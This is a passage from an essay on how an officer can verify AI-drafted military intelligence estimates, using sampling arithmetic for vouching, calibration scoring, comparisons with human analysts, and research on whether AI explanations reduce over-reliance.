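The officer could buy his own satellite image. Suppose this morning's image shows 71 tanks in the vehicle park, compared with 83 in the draft's image from five weeks ago. At the invented rates of loss and replacement used earlier, the park could now hold anywhere from 65 to 96 tanks, so his count doesn't show that the draft's count was wrong, though it does give him a better figure for today. The image won't show whether the engines start, whether the crews are competent or whether some of the tanks belong to a neighboring unit. If he buys an old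 image instead, it may be the same one the drafter used, in which case his count wouldn't be independent evidence.

Some organizations follow whole armies from public sources. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organization in Washington, has published daily updates on the Russian invasion of Ukraine since February 2022. Its technology partners include companies that supply satellite images and location data. *The Russian Military* (Clark, 2025) takes most of its data from hundreds of ISW's updates and describes the army from the General Staff down to small assault groups. Mason Clark, who led ISW's Russia team until the end of 2023, also drew on unclassified discussions with American, allied and Ukrainian specialists. The study has endnotes, so a reader without a security clearance can trace its claims.

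According to Clark, General Valery Gerasimov has commanded the war since January 2023 through five to seven "groups of forces", each with several armies and other units under it. Most armies have become fixed headquarters for a stretch of the front. Divisions command their own depleted battalions along with regiments attached from elsewhere. Russia invaded with more than a hundred battalion tactical groups (small mixed units) rather than full-strength brigades and regiments. It abandoned these groups after heavy early losses.

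These findings also explain how a public order of battle can go wrong. A video of a division's vehicles outside a village shows that some of the division was there, but an observer who assumes the division was at full official strength will count soldiers who don't exist. The observer may also assign an attached regiment to the wrong division. Clark traces a related error to the years before the invasion, when Western assessments included capabilities that Russia intended to have but lacked. He wants new forecasts to start from how the army fights now.

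Public evidence is also limited because people film units that are fighting or on the move, so a brigade in its barracks far from the front leaves few traces. This weakness matters more for the invented brigade. Without the Russian army's own records, outsiders can't reliably estimate how many mistakes remain.

Even a well-documented study includes judgments that readers can dispute. Clark treats Russia's poor start in 2022 as a departure from the way its army meant to fight, so he sides with those who blame the plan. He judges that the army cannot now carry out large, fast-moving operations, but he warns against concluding that it can't threaten NATO, because it has been fighting a highly effective Ukrainian army. A reader can follow the endnotes to the evidence about units and losses, but that evidence can't show how the same force would do against a different opponent.

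### Scoring earlier drafts

An officer who can't check today's estimate may be able to check last year's. Suppose the system gave ranges for the tank strength of 20 brigades, each with a stated 90 percent chance of containing the true number, and someone photographed every brigade within a day or two of its estimate. About 18 of the ranges should contain the number counted in the photographs. If only 12 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because ranges as good as stated would contain 12 or fewer of the counts less than once in 2,000 tries. The officer should then widen today's range of 70 to 80 before using it.

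A system could get a perfect score by answering "0 to 94" every time, so the scoring also has to account for the width of the ranges. The choice of brigades can also make the system look more accurate than it is, because agencies take new pictures of the brigades they can find, and the test leaves out those that hide well.

A good record on tank counts is weak evidence for the 72-hour figure. If the brigade holds a surprise exercise and takes five days to leave its barracks, that is some evidence against the figure, though a brigade may move faster in a war. Such chances to check are rare, and they help only if someone wrote down the old estimate in a form that can be compared with what happened.

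Officers can't look up a typical error rate in published research either. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* covers 74 studies, but only one open-source intelligence system had its rate of made-up content measured across the whole process. That rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others can't reproduce. The review also found that researchers had tested AI agents only under benign conditions, although an enemy has good reason to plant false reports where an agent will find them.

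### Asking someone who can read the reports

In vouching, someone with access traces the claims and reports the result to someone without it. A DIA analyst who belongs to the intercept's compartment might send the allied officer this note:

> I traced 20 of the 60 claims in the draft, chosen with the random numbers you sent me. Each cited report contains what the draft attributes to it. I have not judged whether the sources are truthful.

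The note reveals very little about sources, so the agencies may agree to it even if they would never release the reports. They may still have to approve it, because confirming even one claim discloses some information.

The last sentence of the note is important. At the CIA meeting in December 2002, the weapons analyst who defended Curveball had far better access than most people in the government. But the analyst was vouching for the content of Curveball's reports, and the colleague's complaint was that nobody had vetted Curveball himself. Anyone who vouches for a report should state whether they have checked the content, the source or both. It also helps if they haven't spent years defending a view of the subject, although a newcomer may miss something odd that an expert would notice.

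### How much a clean sample shows

At 15 minutes a claim, tracing all 60 would take 15 hours, so the voucher traces 20 in five. She finds no errors. If a share p of all claims from such a system is bad, the chance of drawing 20 good ones is

(1 − p)^20

If the true error rate is about 14 percent, the chance that 20 checks find no errors is 5 percent. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean checks. A clean sample of 20 is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15 percent (3/20), at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

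Both figures assume an unlimited number of claims, but this draft has only 60, and the voucher has traced a third of them. If seven of the 60 were bad, a random 20 would miss all seven 4.8 percent of the time. If six were bad, it would miss them all 7.7 percent of the time. Her clean result therefore leaves room for six bad claims, or 10 percent of the draft. All six would be among the 40 claims she didn't trace, and six out of 40 is again 15 percent.

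| Claims traced at random, all good | Bad claims that could remain in the 60 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14 |
| 20 | 6 |
| 30 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 |
| 50 | 1 |

To rule out even one bad claim by the same standard, she would have to trace 57 of the 60.

The table assumes that the voucher notices every bad claim she looks at. If she notices only 70 percent of them, her 20 checks count as only about 14, and the rule of three gives 21 percent instead of 15. If she finds one bad claim in her sample of 20, the draft could contain as many as 11, so correcting that one would not be enough for the officer to approve the rest.

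With random selection, the arithmetic is valid even if the errors are clustered. It isn't valid if the voucher takes the first 20 claims, because the opening pages may be based on better reporting than later ones. The officer should therefore choose the claim numbers himself, at random.

A random sample of claims can easily miss the most important one. If the 72 hours is the draft's only bad claim, 20 random checks will miss it two times out of three. The officer should ask the voucher to trace that claim and the tank count first, then sample the rest. Sampling claims also won't reveal facts that the draft leaves out, such as the eight broken tanks.

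### Why readable claims are a poor sample

If the S-2 does the sampling herself, using only the reports she is allowed to open, her result applies only to the claims those reports cover. Suppose they cover 24 of the 60 claims. She traces 20 of the 24 at random and finds no errors, so probably no more than one of the 24 is wrong. She would get the same result even if all 36 of the other claims were wrong.

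Because one model wrote the whole draft, its accuracy on the reports a reviewer can read is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest. A system that garbles news articles will probably garble intercepts too. But access rules divide reports by how an agency obtained them, so the ones she can't read may also be harder to summarize. News articles come in full sentences with their context, while an intercepted call may be half slang.

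In a hypothetical case, the model gets 2 percent of its claims wrong when it works from images and news articles, and 20 percent when it works from intercepts and agents' reports. The S-2's sample of 20 readable claims will contain no errors about two times in three, even though about seven of the 36 closed claims are wrong. The error rate could instead be higher for the public material, if it is disorganized and the secret reports follow a strict format. She can't tell from the readable claims which is the case.

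Dividing the job works better. The S-2 traces all 24 claims that she can read, and the voucher still checks 20 claims but draws them from the other 36. If neither finds an error, probably no more than three bad claims remain, compared with six when the voucher sampled the whole draft.

### Does a human author deserve more trust?

Often nobody is available to vouch for an estimate. Suppose the officer then has two identically worded estimates of the brigade, one by a DIA analyst and one by a model, and can't trace either to its sources. It seems natural to trust the analyst more. She has read the reports, he can question her about them, she is accountable for the result, and she writes slowly enough for reviewers to keep up.

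In a 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin treats all intelligence as delegation and divides what decision-makers delegate into sensing (collecting information about the world) and sense-making (working out what it means). On that view, being untraceable is not a fault unique to machines. A model that drafts estimates does part of the sense-making, while satellites and case officers still do the sensing. The officer therefore has to decide whether his reasons for trusting an analyst with that part also apply to a model.

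Analysts have not always read the underlying reports. They also use summaries, databases and each other's papers, and may remember a fact long after forgetting its source. In his acknowledgments, Clark thanks two colleagues for finding the sources of data points that he only vaguely recalled. Looking for the sources before the study came out was good practice, although the search started from remembered data.

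Reading the reporting doesn't guarantee a sound judgment either. The official commission on the Iraq failure found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", as quoted in a 2008 report by RAND, an American research institute. RAND adds that collection and the reliability of sources were also at issue.

A retrieval system's log can list every passage the model received, while hardly anyone could list everything an analyst read in the past month. But the log doesn't show which passage led to which sentence, and if no passage mentions the 72 hours, it can show only that the figure came from somewhere else. The log helps the officer only if someone with access reads it.

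Human analysts work with the same kind of software. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can slowly make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain. He adds that the effects rarely show up as immediate mistakes. If he is right, it may be fairer to compare a model with an analyst who has an hour and a screen full of summaries than with one who has a week to think.

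The argument from pace depends mostly on how many drafts an agency releases. If an analyst takes three days to write an estimate with 60 claims, one reviewer can trace them all in that time. A model that writes 40 such estimates a day produces 2,400 claims. Tracing them at 15 minutes each takes 600 hours, or a full day's work for 75 reviewers. The agency could prevent the model's speed from doing harm by holding back every draft until someone has checked it.

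Agencies will be under pressure not to wait. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* calls tradecraft, not technology, a primary constraint on intelligence in the AI era. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees growing pressure for radical change to meet customers' demands and warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they realize it. His warning is a fair objection to tracing every sentence, since even a perfect estimate is useless if it arrives after the attack.

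Sampling is a partial solution. Two reviewers could trace 60 random claims from the day's 2,400 in about a day, and finding no errors would put the error rate below about 5 percent. That would be useful to the agency that runs the system, but up to about 120 claims could still be wrong, and nobody would know which of the 40 estimates contained them. The Decoder reports that the CIA's planned assistants will also help verify findings. This could speed up the tracing, though a model checking a draft may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

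Directive 505 keeps staff formally accountable for analysis that draws on AI. That accountability means less if one analyst has to sign 40 drafts a day, because she has only 12 minutes for each and would be answering for claims she had no time to check. Human authorship doesn't guarantee useful accountability either. MACV's intelligence officers answered to superiors who wanted a low count of the enemy, and they produced one. The officer checking an estimate needs to know what the signature covers and who would punish a mistake.

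A record of the review would help with that. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor wants each product to include a record of what the AI proposed and what the analyst accepted or rejected. He also notes that an analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an AI system knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't. Suitor works for a company that designs such systems, so he has an interest in the remedy. The gap he describes is real, and it exists only because a person chose which parts of the report to give the model.

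Direct comparisons of people and models have been inconclusive. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge in which GPT-4o scored 91.25 percent and 30 human experts averaged 72.24 percent. It contrasts this with the Microsoft study of real analysts' tasks, where no model did acceptably on complex descriptions of attackers. Newer models would probably do better at both. But estimating a brigade is much more like the analysts' tasks than the multiple-choice test, and the review recommends leaving verification and reporting to analysts for now.

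An officer who has only the text has good reason to trust the model's version less than the analyst's. He can assume that the analyst at least decided to stand behind the 72 hours, but not that anyone did so for the model's version. Most of that difference disappears if a named analyst has opened the reports behind the machine draft's main claims, because the officer is then relying on her. Her name on the draft doesn't reduce the difference if she hasn't read it.

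### When an explanation helps

The officer still has the advantage of being able to question a human analyst. He could phone her and ask why she wrote 72 hours, whereas a model's explanation of its own reasons is less dependable. An agency can make up for this to some extent by removing a document and rerunning the request, while nobody can remove a document from an analyst's memory. Either way, the officer receives an explanation, and researchers have tested whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad.

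Explanations from an AI have rarely helped a person and the AI together do better than either alone, though many had hoped they would. Fok and Weld (2023) theorize in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and most tasks don't allow easy verification, however the AI explains itself.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more encouraging result the same year in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants looked for the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance (accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong) if they made checking the advice easier than solving the maze. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well, because checking a line drawn through a maze is much faster than finding one.

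*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a large experiment with language models in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. *PaperTrail* (2026) attributes the experiment to Kim and colleagues and adds that the sources also helped people rely on the model when it was right.

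An explanation that makes readers accept everything more readily can help or harm, depending on how often the system is right. The commander in the earlier example gains a day when he relies on a true statement and loses three when he relies on a false one. Suppose an explanation raises his acceptance of both kinds by 15 percentage points, leaving him no better at telling them apart. If 80 of 100 statements are true, he accepts 12 more true ones and 3 more false ones, and gains three days. If only 60 are true, he accepts 9 more true ones and 6 more false ones, and loses nine days.

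Making people generally more cautious is not enough. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), measures that force people to think before accepting advice reduce over-reliance but don't make them better at choosing when to rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes another experiment that used three such measures. Some participants in it became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. *Justified or Just Convincing?* proposes judging a justification by whether it helps someone decide if the answer is correct.

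*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues that provides the most direct evidence on what readers do. Participants saw a model's verdict on a claim and could open two passages of evidence. Explanations took different forms, including highlighted words and step-by-step reasoning. About 64 percent of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Unlike in Kim and colleagues' study, explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. One likely reason is that participants could read the evidence, and many used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

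The allied officer is in the position of a participant whose evidence passages are locked. He gets the explanation, which may make him readier to agree, but not the sources that would let him catch it out. Consider this rationale for the 72 hours:

> The brigade has just returned from an exercise and has received fuel and ammunition. Its army trains for rapid deployment.

Each sentence sounds relevant, and none contains a time. He can't check the fuel, and even if he could, it wouldn't tell him whether the brigade needs three days or nine. A more useful rationale would contain something that he can test:

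> We have no report of how long this brigade takes to move. We assume that three trains leave a day apart and that each takes a day to arrive. If they left 12 hours apart, the last tanks would arrive after 48 hours.

He can do that sum, see that it allows no time for unloading, and perhaps find out from public sources how many trains the line can carry. The rationale is less persuasive, but he can challenge it. He still has to take the number of working tanks on trust, because that depends on the intercept.

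The form of the explanation may also matter. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests explanations that present evidence without recommending a verdict. In one version, the model gives a case for and against a claim, which has shown promise in other fact-checking work but doesn't remove over-reliance. For the brigade, a drafting system could give the best reasons for three days and the best reasons for nine. But if the officer can't open any of the sources, he may choose whichever case reads better.

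These experiments mostly involve ordinary people with little at stake. The participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* were members of the public reading about science, and the paper suggests that motivated professionals might be less inclined to accept a model's explanation. Intelligence officers may well be more skeptical, but skepticism alone would lead them to reject true warnings along with false ones, and it is dangerous to dismiss warnings about a brigade that is really there.
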